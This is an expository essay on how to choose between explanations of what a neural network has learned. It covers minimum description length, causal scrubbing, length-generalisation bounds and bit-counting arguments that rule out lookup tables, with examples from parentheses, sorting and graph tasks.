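# Telling apart explanations of what a neural network has learned by compression, capacity and data-independent metrics

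## What it means to prefer one explanation of a network to another

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A network is a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting method, so researchers propose explanations afterwards, for example that the network has memorised its answers or that it runs a particular algorithm. Several explanations often fit every example, so some researchers propose choosing among them by other criteria, such as the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, how much information a network of that size can hold, the shape of the loss (the training error as a function of the weights) around the trained weights, or statistics of the weights.

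In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read a string of up to 40 parentheses and answer true or false. The networks had one to three layers and a width of 64. By design, two rules give the right answer on every training string. EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. NESTED also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from left to right. The string `(())` passes both rules and `(()(` fails both. Strings like `())(` pass only EQUAL-COUNT, and Li and colleagues kept all of them out of training.

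Preferring one explanation of a network to another means predicting what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. A three-layer network from this population classifies new strings of the familiar kind almost perfectly, and "it counts" explains that as well as "it checks nesting" does. But a network that counts would accept strings like `())(`, while one that checks nesting would reject them. Of the 270 networks in the study, some accepted nearly all such strings and others rejected nearly all of them.

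An explanation here is a claim about how a network produces its behaviour, stated precisely enough that its length can be measured in bits. Two explanations are extensionally equivalent over a set of inputs if they predict the same output for every input in the set. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED are extensionally equivalent over the training strings but not over all strings. Other pairs are equivalent over all strings, such as a program that checks nesting with a running counter and one that checks it with a stack.

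### Counting bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write the object down in some fixed language, the reference language. When that language is a general-purpose programming language U, the length of the shortest program p that prints an object x and then halts is the object's Kolmogorov complexity:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every x, as Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Computing description lengths in practice therefore requires a narrower language, where a search for the shortest description can succeed.

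To choose between hypotheses, Grünwald sets out the two-part code, the earliest form of the minimum description length principle (MDL) that the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on. One describes the hypothesis H, then describes the data D with the help of H, and picks the H with the smallest total:

L(H) + L(D|H)

If H assigns probabilities to the data, then L(D|H) = −log2 P(D|H). This is 0 bits if H makes the data certain, and 10 bits if H gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024.

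Suppose the data are a string of 1,000 bits, 01 repeated 500 times, and the language has two forms of description, with one bit to indicate which one is used. The literal form lists the string and takes 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 bits. The rule form gives the length of the pattern (4 bits), the pattern (2 bits) and the number of repetitions (10 bits, enough for any number up to 1,023), so with the indicator bit L(H) = 17. Another 10 bits give the number of positions that break the rule, here zero, for a total of 27. If we flip ten bits at random, each exception adds 10 bits for its position, and the total rises to 127, still far below 1,001. The rule form becomes longer than the literal form only at the 98th exception, when it takes 27 + 980 = 1,007 bits. Its advantage also increases with the length of the string, because the literal form grows at the same rate as the string, while a description of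 the form "n repetitions of 01" grows only as about log2(n), as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out.

The same arithmetic applies to the parentheses. The training set has a million strings, half of them true. A lookup table, which stores an answer for each input rather than computing it, needs one bit per label, so up to a million bits (fewer, since short strings recur). EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED each take a few hundred bits at most as short programs, and both account for every label. Li and colleagues describe a third candidate, FIRST-SYMBOL, which answers true whenever the string begins with an opening parenthesis. It has the shortest description of all, but it gets half of the false strings wrong. A third of the 750,000 strings it accepts are therefore mistakes, and specifying which ones takes about 750,000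 × 0.918 ≈ 689,000 bits. The two-part code thus rules out both the lookup table and FIRST-SYMBOL.

### How much depends on the language

Between the two surviving rules the total comes down to L(H), and L(H) depends on the reference language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) give the short proof in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* Any program written in language B will run in language A if one puts an interpreter for B in front of it. So K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c, where c is roughly the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The argument works in the other direction as well, and with c as the larger of the two constants,

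|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

Changing the language can therefore lengthen one description by c and shorten the other by c, so only a difference in length of more than 2c is guaranteed to keep the same sign in both languages.

In a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Kolmogorov supposed that "reasonable" languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but the theorem does not guarantee that c is this small. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to rig a language in favour of any string by copying an existing language and adding one very short program that runs the long program for printing that string. The constant between the two languages must then be large enough to cover the difference in length between the two programs. A constant of this kind matters little for long strings, but *Calculating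 Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that it can matter a great deal for short ones.

The lookup table is hundreds of thousands of bits longer than the rules, so the rules are simpler on Kolmogorov's estimate in any reasonable language. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED differ by only a handful of symbols, so a change of language can easily reverse their order. If they are written as programs with a running counter, EQUAL-COUNT is shorter, because it tests only whether the counter ends at zero, while NESTED must also test that the counter never drops below zero. NESTED is shorter when the rules are written as grammars. Two productions, `S → (S)S` and `S → nothing`, generate exactly the nested strings, and generating every string with equal counts takes a third, `S → )S(S`. A programming language with a parser for such grammars in its standard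 library would therefore make NESTED the shorter rule. This is consistent with the theorem, since a parser is much longer than the difference between the two rules.

How briefly a function can be described depends on which operators are allowed. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, searches for equations that fit astronomical data and measures the description length of an equation's structure as k log n, where k is the number of nodes in its tree and n is the number of distinct symbols in it. By this measure, tan x takes 2 × log2 2 = 2 bits, while sin x / cos x, the same function, takes 5 × log2 4 = 10 bits. The 2-bit version is available only if someone put tan on the list of operators.

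Grünwald disputes the charge that description length is arbitrary. He argues that in the refined version of MDL, the family of hypotheses under comparison determines the code, not the analyst. The complexity of a family is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses it contains. This works well for comparing polynomials of degree one with polynomials of degree two. It does not help with the parentheses example, where each "family" contains a single rule and so has complexity zero, the logarithm of one. Separating the two rules again requires assigning a description length to each, which depends on the choice of language.

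### Shorter, and true of this network

If everyone agreed on a language and EQUAL-COUNT had the shorter description in it, that would be a fact about the rule, not about any particular network. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks on the parentheses task, varying only the random seed and the order of the data. Most learned EQUAL-COUNT and some learned NESTED. For each rule, L(H) and L(D|H) are the same whichever network is being explained, because they depend only on the rule and the training labels. Choosing between the rules by these two lengths therefore gives the same answer for a network that learned EQUAL-COUNT and one that learned NESTED, and that answer must be wrong for one of them.

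For some networks, neither EQUAL-COUNT nor NESTED is the right explanation. Some of the one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) classified the familiar strings correctly but used FIRST-SYMBOL for strings left out of training. The researchers suspect that a circuit for this heuristic was left over from early in training, and that the network had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A correct account of such a network is longer than either rule, because it has to contain a method for familiar strings, the heuristic for the others, and whatever switches between them.

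None of this refutes MDL, which is not a method for identifying the true mechanism. Grünwald calls it a strategy for choosing models from limited data and rejects the interpretation that simple models are more likely to be true. He defends the strategy on the grounds that a simple model's error on the data seen so far is a fair guide to its error on future data from the same source. This defence doesn't cover the strings on which EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED disagree, because they come from a different source. Training might still favour short rules, in which case a rule's length would be evidence about what a network has learned, but whether it does is an empirical question.

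A short description of a network may not explain it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games through self-play alone. Its rules and learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so its very large set of weights contains little information by Kolmogorov's measure. "Run this training program" is nearly a complete description of the weights, but it is useless to someone who wants to know how AlphaZero picks a move. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the same point with a zip file, which compresses a document but doesn't help anyone understand it.

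Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. Only explanatory faithfulness bears on what is true of a particular network. Causal scrubbing is one method meant to test for it. This method swaps activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. Even explanatory faithfulness may not single out one explanation, however. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search through the circuits of a small network trained on XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Several incompatible explanations passed the usual tests, and there was no agreed criterion for choosing among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation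 of a network is unique. If they are right, current tests do not yet identify it. Using description length to rank explanations that already match the network's internals is more defensible than using it instead of examining those internals.

### What each measure needs

The remaining measures depend on more than the rule and the labels. Capacity is the largest amount of arbitrary information, in bits, that training can store in a network of a given size. It depends on the network's size and design, so a network that counts and a network that checks nesting have the same capacity if they share an architecture. Capacity does determine whether a lookup table would fit in the network.

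Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits of the phenomenon it leaves unexplained. This is a two-part code with the network's behaviour as the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty with putting a network's weights into a two-part code, which is that the code length depends on how finely the weights are rounded. The prequential code avoids this difficulty. A sender transmits the training labels in blocks and encodes each block using a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver has the same inputs, initial weights and training procedure, so it can repeat the training and obtain the final network without being sent any weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights around a solution shrinks as the tolerated loss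 falls. Spectral exponents describe how quickly the large eigenvalues of a matrix computed from a layer's weights become rarer as their size increases.

A measure can be "data-independent" in three senses. It may need no training data but still require running the network on other inputs. It may need an input distribution but no samples from it. For example, one can compute the mean and covariance of a linear layer's outputs from those of its inputs, without running the layer. Finally, it may need only the network's parameters, in which case it is a weights-only metric.

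| Measure | What it needs | What it describes | Independence from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit counts | Network size, capacity, and the number of answers a table would hold | Whether a lookup table could fit | Needs the number of inputs, not the inputs |
| Surprise accounting | A written explanation, the network, and a behaviour specified over some inputs | How much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for | Needs no training data; a distribution can be enough |
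| Prequential code | Labelled training data in a fixed order, initial weights, training procedure | The labels, together with what training extracts from them | None |
| LLC | Trained weights and a loss over a data distribution | The shape of the loss around those weights | Needs only a distribution by definition, but samples in practice |
| Spectral exponents | Weight matrices | The spread of their eigenvalues | Weights-only |

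The LLC is the hardest of these metrics to classify as data-dependent or data-independent. Its definition uses a loss averaged over a whole distribution, so it doesn't depend on a particular sample, but Wang and Murfet, like others, estimate it from samples. When they computed it for the same 15 parentheses networks on three different datasets, they got different values. The weights had not changed, so the LLC is a property of a network and a data distribution together.

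## Checking whether more tests on inputs would settle the question

Running a network on more inputs takes less work than any of these measures and sometimes settles the question. For example, a network that accepts the two-symbol string `)(` does not follow NESTED, however many bits NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT take to describe. A data-independent measure is needed only if no such distinguishing input exists or nobody knows where to look for one.

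If two explanations predict the same output for every input, researchers can still try to tell them apart by changing the network's activations while it runs.

### Swapping activations

Causal scrubbing turns a claim about a network's internals into a prediction about its performance. The claim must be written as a graph in which each node represents a quantity and is matched to the part of the network that supposedly computes it.

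Suppose someone proposes that a network uses two components to check whether parentheses are correctly nested. Component A computes whether the counts of opening and closing parentheses are equal, and component B computes whether the closing parentheses ever outnumber the opening ones, which would be a violation. The network answers true if the counts are equal and there is no violation. If this explanation is right, A's activations on the string `(())` matter only because they encode "equal counts", so its activations on any other string with equal counts should work just as well. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on `())(` and copies A's activations into the run on `(())`. For B, the experimenter copies activations from a string without a violation, such as `((`. Any part of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant gets its activations from a random string. If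 the explanation is right, the network should still answer true after these replacements.

If A and B have inputs of their own in the graph, the procedure repeats for those, working backwards from the output. The experimenter then averages the loss over thousands of random draws and compares this scrubbed loss with two others, the network's ordinary loss and its loss when the correct answers are shuffled:

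loss recovered = (scrubbed − shuffled) / (ordinary − shuffled) × 100%

A score near 100% means that the swaps did no damage on average.

Setting a supposedly irrelevant component to zero is simpler than filling it with activations from a random input, but it can hide what the component does. For example, a network trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) may learn to use a backup component whenever its main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component then barely affects performance, so it looks irrelevant. Activations from a random input don't trigger the backup, so the rest of the network uses the wrong values and performance drops.

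### Wrong explanations that pass

One can check causal scrubbing on small graphs written by hand, where the right explanation is known. For example, a graph might add four digits as ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, and an explanation could propose any of 24 orders of addition. Swapping x0 and x1 leaves the scrubbed loss at zero, as it should, because every partial sum stays the same. Other orders raise the loss, by more when they get more partial sums wrong.

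The method is less reliable when the network itself makes mistakes. Suppose the task is to add three digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, and the network adds all four correctly but then adds 2 to the result. Its average error is 2. A false explanation says that the network ignores the final number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random:

- In half of the draws the replacement equals the original, and the error is still 2.
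- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1, which cancels the network's mistake and gives an error of 0.
- In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, which equals the network's ordinary error. Shuffled answers give an error of about 6, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The same cancellation occurs in a network that is supposed to compute XOR but returns its first input bit, and so is wrong on half of the inputs. To test the false explanation that it returns the second bit, scrubbing randomises the first bit, and the network is still wrong half of the time.

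Comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's on each input exposes both errors. In the addition example, the two outputs differ by 2 in half of the draws. Some researchers still prefer average loss, because comparing outputs penalises an explanation for leaving out noise. For example, a randomly initialised network does nothing of interest, but an explanation of its exact outputs would have to reproduce every quirk. Others reply that what is noise on one set of inputs may matter on another. A leftover circuit for memorised answers could shift the outputs slightly up and down on the test set without doing harm, but make them badly wrong on other inputs. This reply seems right if the goal is to predict behaviour on new inputs.

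Comparing outputs doesn't fully solve the problem either. If two components each produce the behaviour and a third cancels one of them, an explanation that includes only one component matches the outputs but misses most of the mechanism. Another option is to search for the most damaging swaps that the explanation allows. This prevents the effects of good and bad swaps from cancelling out, but the result is a less informative measure of how wrong the explanation is.

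Causal scrubbing also has difficulty with extensionally equivalent explanations. Consider a graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and computes whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. For positive numbers this is the same as x0 > x1, so an explanation with the single node "x0 > x1" gets a scrubbed loss of zero, even though the graph never compares x0 with x1 directly. The two formulas give different answers when x0 = −1 and x1 = 1. Because the single node covers everything between the inputs and the output, the experiment tests only the output.

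Causal scrubbing can still sometimes distinguish two algorithms for the same function. Quicksort and merge sort both sort a list, but they produce different intermediate lists. Someone might break quicksort into several nodes and match each to a part of the network. If the network actually runs merge sort, the swaps should spoil its output. An explanation that specifies more intermediate steps permits more swaps and is easier to refute.

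### How many explanations survive

That argument assumes that a network running merge sort has no parts whose activations also happen to track the steps of quicksort. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the XOR study mentioned earlier, shows that such an assumption can be false. The researchers searched the study's network exhaustively in two ways, which was feasible because it has only two hidden layers of three neurons each.

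They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each of these 85 circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, more than 45,000 in all.

The second search started from two candidate algorithms. One computes (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), and the other computes (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each intermediate value. To test a match, they set the neurons to the activations they have on another input, changed the algorithm's intermediate value accordingly, and checked that the network and the algorithm still gave the same output. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including at least one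 for each algorithm, so both algorithms passed a test on the network's internals.

Larger networks have more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits after searching only its last few layers. In their experiments, preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

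These counts overstate the disagreement for anyone who only wants to know which algorithm a network runs, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR is also unusually easy to match by accident, since only 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits exist and a few neurons can easily track several of them. The intermediate lists of a sorting algorithm are much harder to match. Consistent with this, networks in the study that had to compute several gates at once had fewer valid explanations per network, with the number falling until about four gates. Whether it falls far enough in large networks is unknown. The researchers suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour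 and helps to control it.

### When finite testing amounts to a proof

Tests on outputs face a more familiar doubt. A network and an explanation may agree on every input so far and differ on the next one. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, work out when enough testing removes this doubt. Their central quantity is length complexity. For a class of hypotheses and a limit c on description length,

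N(c) is the smallest n such that any two different functions in the class with descriptions of length at most c disagree on some input of length at most n.

N(c) is always finite. Only finitely many descriptions have at most c bits, so there are finitely many pairs of them. Each pair that describes different functions has a shortest input on which the functions disagree, and N(c) is the length of the longest of these inputs.

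Suppose a network's function and a proposed explanation both belong to the class and can each be described in at most c bits. If they agree on every input up to length N(c), they agree on all inputs. The limit on description length therefore makes it possible to prove that the two functions are identical with a finite number of tests.

Finite automata are the simplest example. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The number of states, c, is a rough stand-in for description length. Testing every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols is enough to tell apart any two automata with c states that behave differently. With five states, that means all binary strings of up to eight symbols, or 511 tests. With 20 states, it means strings of up to 38 symbols, or about 550 billion tests.

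For other classes, N(c) exists but no algorithm can compute it or even an upper limit on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper limit exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. Given such a limit, we can decide this by comparing the two functions on all inputs up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that decides equivalence lets us find a limit by listing all pairs of descriptions up to c bits, discarding the equivalent pairs, and searching for the first disagreement in each of the rest. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, the kind used earlier to write down NESTED, so no computable limit exists for them.

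For transformers, the results concern C-RASP, a small programming language for functions that count symbols. EQUAL-COUNT is a C-RASP program with one layer of counting that compares the two counts at the end of the string. NESTED, which must also compare them at every position, can be written with two layers. Chen and colleagues found limits for simple one-layer programs and for a restricted type of two-layer program, which lacks constant terms and cannot express nesting even up to a fixed depth. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) then showed that no computable limit exists for two-layer programs in general.

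Their proof uses polynomial equations with whole-number unknowns. For any such equation, they construct a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. No algorithm can tell in general whether these equations have solutions, so no algorithm can tell in general whether a C-RASP program accepts any string. This is the same as checking whether the program is equivalent to one that rejects every string.

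| Class of hypotheses | Measure of size | Input length that is enough to separate any two |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Description length | No computable limit |
| Simple one-layer C-RASP | Integers up to T | On the order of T² |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | Integers up to T, K attention heads | T to a power that grows at most in proportion to K |
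| General C-RASP, two or more layers | Program length | No computable limit |
| Transformers that don't round inside attention, two or more layers | Size of the transformer | No computable limit |
| Transformers that round everywhere to fixed precision | Precision, width and depth | Exponential, and no better limit is possible in the worst case |

Transformers on real hardware round everywhere, so the last row applies to them. But the exponential limit it gives is of little practical use. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With p = 16, no test on strings shorter than 65,536 symbols could distinguish it from a network that rejects everything.

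Such a string is long but easy to describe. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the length of inputs after compression, which writes a repeated block once along with the number of repetitions. For one-layer C-RASP and for a fragment equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, any two different programs disagree on some input whose compressed length is polynomial in the size of the programs. Testing only compressible inputs reduces the number of tests from doubly exponential to exponential in program size.

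The number of tests that would be enough depends on how short a program for the function can be. The program for "more than k copies of a" needs only about log k symbols, so Zetzsche and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the number of examples that is polynomial in k. For "an even number of copies of a, and at most 2k", their program lists the permitted numbers, so its length grows in proportion to k and the upper limit becomes exponential in k. In their experiments, trained transformers extended the first rule almost perfectly to longer strings but failed on the second at moderate k. This fits the theory, although an upper limit cannot show that the second rule actually requires exponentially many examples.

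The theory also gives a guarantee for choosing the shortest description. Chen and colleagues study a learner that returns the simplest hypothesis consistent with all inputs up to some length. When simplicity means program length, they identify this learner with MDL. Once the inputs reach length N(c), the learner always finds the right function if its complexity is at most c, and no learner can guarantee this with shorter inputs. Below that length, two functions may both fit, and the one with the shorter description may be wrong.

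The guarantee requires testing every input up to the limit, or at least those that would reveal a difference. Li and colleagues trained their networks on strings up to twenty times as long as needed to separate EQUAL-COUNT from NESTED, but none of those strings could separate them. The guarantee also requires knowing c, which cannot be determined from outputs alone. However many tests a network passes, some function with a longer description also passes them all and differs from the explanation on a later input. The network's weights describe its function, but that description is so long that the resulting limit is useless. Finding a smaller c requires other evidence of how complicated the network's function can be, which a data-independent measure might provide. Even then, the proof shows that two functions are identical, not that the network computes its function by the steps in the explanation.

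### Two cases where the right inputs were enough

Transformers that sort numbers show how much the choice of inputs can matter. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers into ascending order. Each layer had a single attention head, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw information from other positions in its input. Each of the 60,000 training steps used 4,096 new lists, and the networks ended with near-zero loss. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention, some networks, which they call single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The accuracy of the others, which they call two-stage, fell to about zero.

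Single-stage and two-stage networks are indistinguishable on random lists of 16 numbers. On longer lists, the single-stage networks fail while the two-stage networks remain almost perfect. This happens because the network has to find the next larger number at each step, and longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close together. At the training length, attention spreads over about 3.6 candidates in a single-stage network, compared with about 1.5 in either layer of a two-stage network. At eight times that length, the first layer attends to 8.7 candidates in a single-stage network and 3.1 in a two-stage network.

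Single-stage networks fail even on short lists if the numbers are consecutive, such as 40 to 55 in scrambled order. A random list of 16 numbers from 1 to 128 has this form about once in 10^18 draws, so a researcher sampling from the training distribution would practically never see one.

Which kind of network emerges depends on the initial weights. With both layers initialised at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead made none of them two-stage. The mechanism that uses fewer layers was therefore more common at equal scales, and it was the one that failed on longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number instead, Gatmiry and colleagues found that the single-stage networks coped better with longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many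 numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The simplicity of a mechanism therefore did not predict whether it would do better or worse outside training.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave two-layer transformers random graphs of 20 nodes, with each possible edge present with probability 0.08. The network had to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. One possible explanation is that the network learned an algorithm that traces paths step by step, which amounts to multiplying the graph's table of connections by itself. The other is that it learned a heuristic that predicts a path whenever both nodes have many edges.

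The trained networks got every pair right on almost all new random graphs. The researchers then tried graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every node linked to all the others in its group. The share of graphs with every pair right fell to nearly zero on both kinds. The linked groups test the heuristic directly because every node has nine edges, against an average of about 1.5 in training, so a network that relies on the number of edges would treat the two groups as connected. Failure on these graphs rules out the algorithm, but it does not by itself establish the heuristic, since other shortcuts could fail there too.

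The network's size does not explain the failure. For a simplified type of transformer, Ye and colleagues prove that L layers are enough to trace paths of up to 3^L steps, but that L layers with non-negative weights cannot handle every graph with longer paths. Two layers can therefore trace nine steps, the length of a ten-node chain. They also show that, if relabelling the nodes makes no difference to the network, its weights are the sum of a part that traces paths and a part that counts edges. A network can therefore combine the two methods in different proportions. Training on graphs with paths beyond the network's reach strengthens the edge-counting part, while training on graphs within its reach strengthens the path-tracing part. Ye and colleagues report that both simplified and standard transformers learned the path-tracing algorithm when trained only on graphs within reach.

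## Ruling out a lookup table by counting bits

A finite set of correct answers cannot by itself rule out a lookup table, because a table could contain exactly those answers. But a table needs another entry for every new input, while a program that adds 1 to a number stays the same length however many numbers it is tested on. If a network gives more correct answers than a table of its size could hold, it must be doing something other than looking them up.

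Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, made this argument quantitative while studying whether a mere table could behave as if it had goals.

### The smallest possible table

Harwood calls a program a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, and searches this list for whatever input it receives. The representations can be compressed, with a short codeword standing for a long string and another part of the program translating between the two. The codewords only have to be uniquely decodable, meaning that a reader can tell where each one ends in a sequence without separators.

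Only a few codewords can be short. If l_i is the length in bits of the codeword for string i, the Kraft inequality states that every uniquely decodable code satisfies

Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1

A one-bit codeword uses half of this budget and a two-bit codeword uses a quarter, so making some codewords shorter forces others to be longer.

Now take a table with M entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, in which string i appears n_i times. The length of the table is Σ n_i l_i. The shortest table uses the whole budget, so the sum above equals 1. Minimising the length under this constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier, gives codewords for which 2^(−l_i) is proportional to n_i. Since the n_i add up to M, this means that 2^(−l_i) = n_i/M, or l_i = log2(M/n_i). With p_i = n_i/M for the frequency of string i, the shortest table has length

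L_min = Σ n_i log2(M/n_i) = M × Σ p_i log2(1/p_i) = M·H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the frequencies, which is the average number of bits per entry under the best possible code.

Harwood's example is a black box that runs a one-million-bit program and seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. If all the strings in a lookup table are different, N input-output pairs make 2N entries of log2(2N) bits each. The table then takes 2N·log2(2N) bits, which reaches one million at about N = 31,400. A million-bit program that gets more than 31,400 such inputs right cannot be a table of this kind.

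A table needs fewer bits when its answers repeat. Suppose a table holds a million different strings of parentheses, half labelled "true" and half "false". Each string appears once among two million entries and takes 20.9 bits, while "true" and "false" each make up a quarter of the entries and take 2 bits. The total is 22.9 million bits, compared with 41.9 million if every answer were different. Harwood therefore recommends testing inputs that should produce many different outputs.

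The formula counts only the table's entries and omits the code that searches the table and translates the codewords. That code can be much longer than the entries. For a hundred pairs of billion-bit strings, the entries take about 1,500 bits, but if the strings have no pattern, the translation code must contain all 200 billion bits. Because the omission makes the table look shorter than it is, it cannot cause anyone to rule out a table wrongly.

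### Tables that do not store their inputs

Harwood's definition can also lead to a wrong exclusion because it requires the table to store its inputs, which many tables don't do. If the inputs are the numbers from 1 to N, the program can store the answer for input 5 in the fifth position and look it up directly. A hash function, which turns any string into a position, extends this to inputs that have no natural order. The table then needs to store only its answers, and its size falls to N times the entropy of those answers. For the million strings of parentheses, this is one million bits instead of 22.9 million. In the example with the thousand zeros, it takes about 62,700 correct answers to exclude a table, twice as many as before.

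The lower bit count is the appropriate one for a neural network, because the network is given its input and does not have to store it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, also count only the labels when they calculate how much a network must memorise, and measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers.

A table needs even fewer bits if it is allowed some errors. If it may be wrong on a tenth of its yes-or-no answers, it needs only 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits per answer, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1. The bit count for a network with 90% accuracy should therefore use about half a bit per question.

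### From a sample to the whole domain

Harwood counts only the inputs that someone has tested. That is enough for a million-bit program, but a network with a billion parameters would need hundreds of millions of tests or more. Random sampling can greatly reduce this number.

Suppose there are ten billion possible questions and a network correctly answers 1,000 of them, picked at random after training. A table with only 99% of the answers would pass this test with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. So if the network is a table, it almost certainly holds more than 99% of the answers and would need room for nearly ten billion entries, even though we tested only 1,000.

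This inference requires that we sample from the same domain we count. Success on random three-digit multiplications does not justify counting the five-digit ones. We also have to allow for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a table with 98% of the answers, and random guesses for the rest, will be right 99% of the time. Guessing helps much less when each question has thousands of possible answers.

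Success on held-out questions rules out a table that contains only the answers seen in training, because such a table would fail on those questions except by luck. But the test is only informative if the questions really were absent from training, which outsiders usually can't check for a language model trained on a large part of the web. Counting bits still works there, because a network can't store a table it has no room for, wherever the answers came from. It also works if training covered the entire domain and left nothing to hold out.

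### How much a network can hold

A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(Pb) possible settings. There are 2^N possible tables of N yes-or-no answers, so the network can store whichever table it is given only if Pb is at least N. With 16-bit parameters, currently the usual precision, it can store at most 16 arbitrary yes-or-no answers per parameter.

The number of parameters alone does not set a ceiling on how much a network can memorise. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise N labels with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are sufficiently different from one another. Ignoring those factors, a million parameters could store a trillion yes-or-no answers. But each parameter would then have to hold about a million bits, and no network in ordinary use has parameters that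 precise.

Training uses far fewer than all 16 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many it does use by training transformers on random data. A model that gives the right value for 2^100 may have memorised or calculated it, but random data can't be calculated, so the network must have stored whatever it can predict.

The training data were sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Each token was drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token holds 11 bits and a sequence holds 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences using the network's predictions. The difference between that number and the original 704 bits per sequence is the amount the network has memorised.

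They repeated this with larger and larger datasets. Each network memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size, the total number of bits it memorised stopped rising. That maximum is the network's capacity. Across networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can memorise about 5,100 of the sequences.

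Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. At 16-bit precision, individual networks ranged from 2.86 bits per parameter for a narrow network with eight layers to 3.94 for a somewhat wider one with two layers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store when the facts appear in ordinary sentences. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The facts about each person, excluding the name, amount to 47.6 bits of information. A network also has to learn the sentences around the facts, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured only how well it predicted the names and facts.

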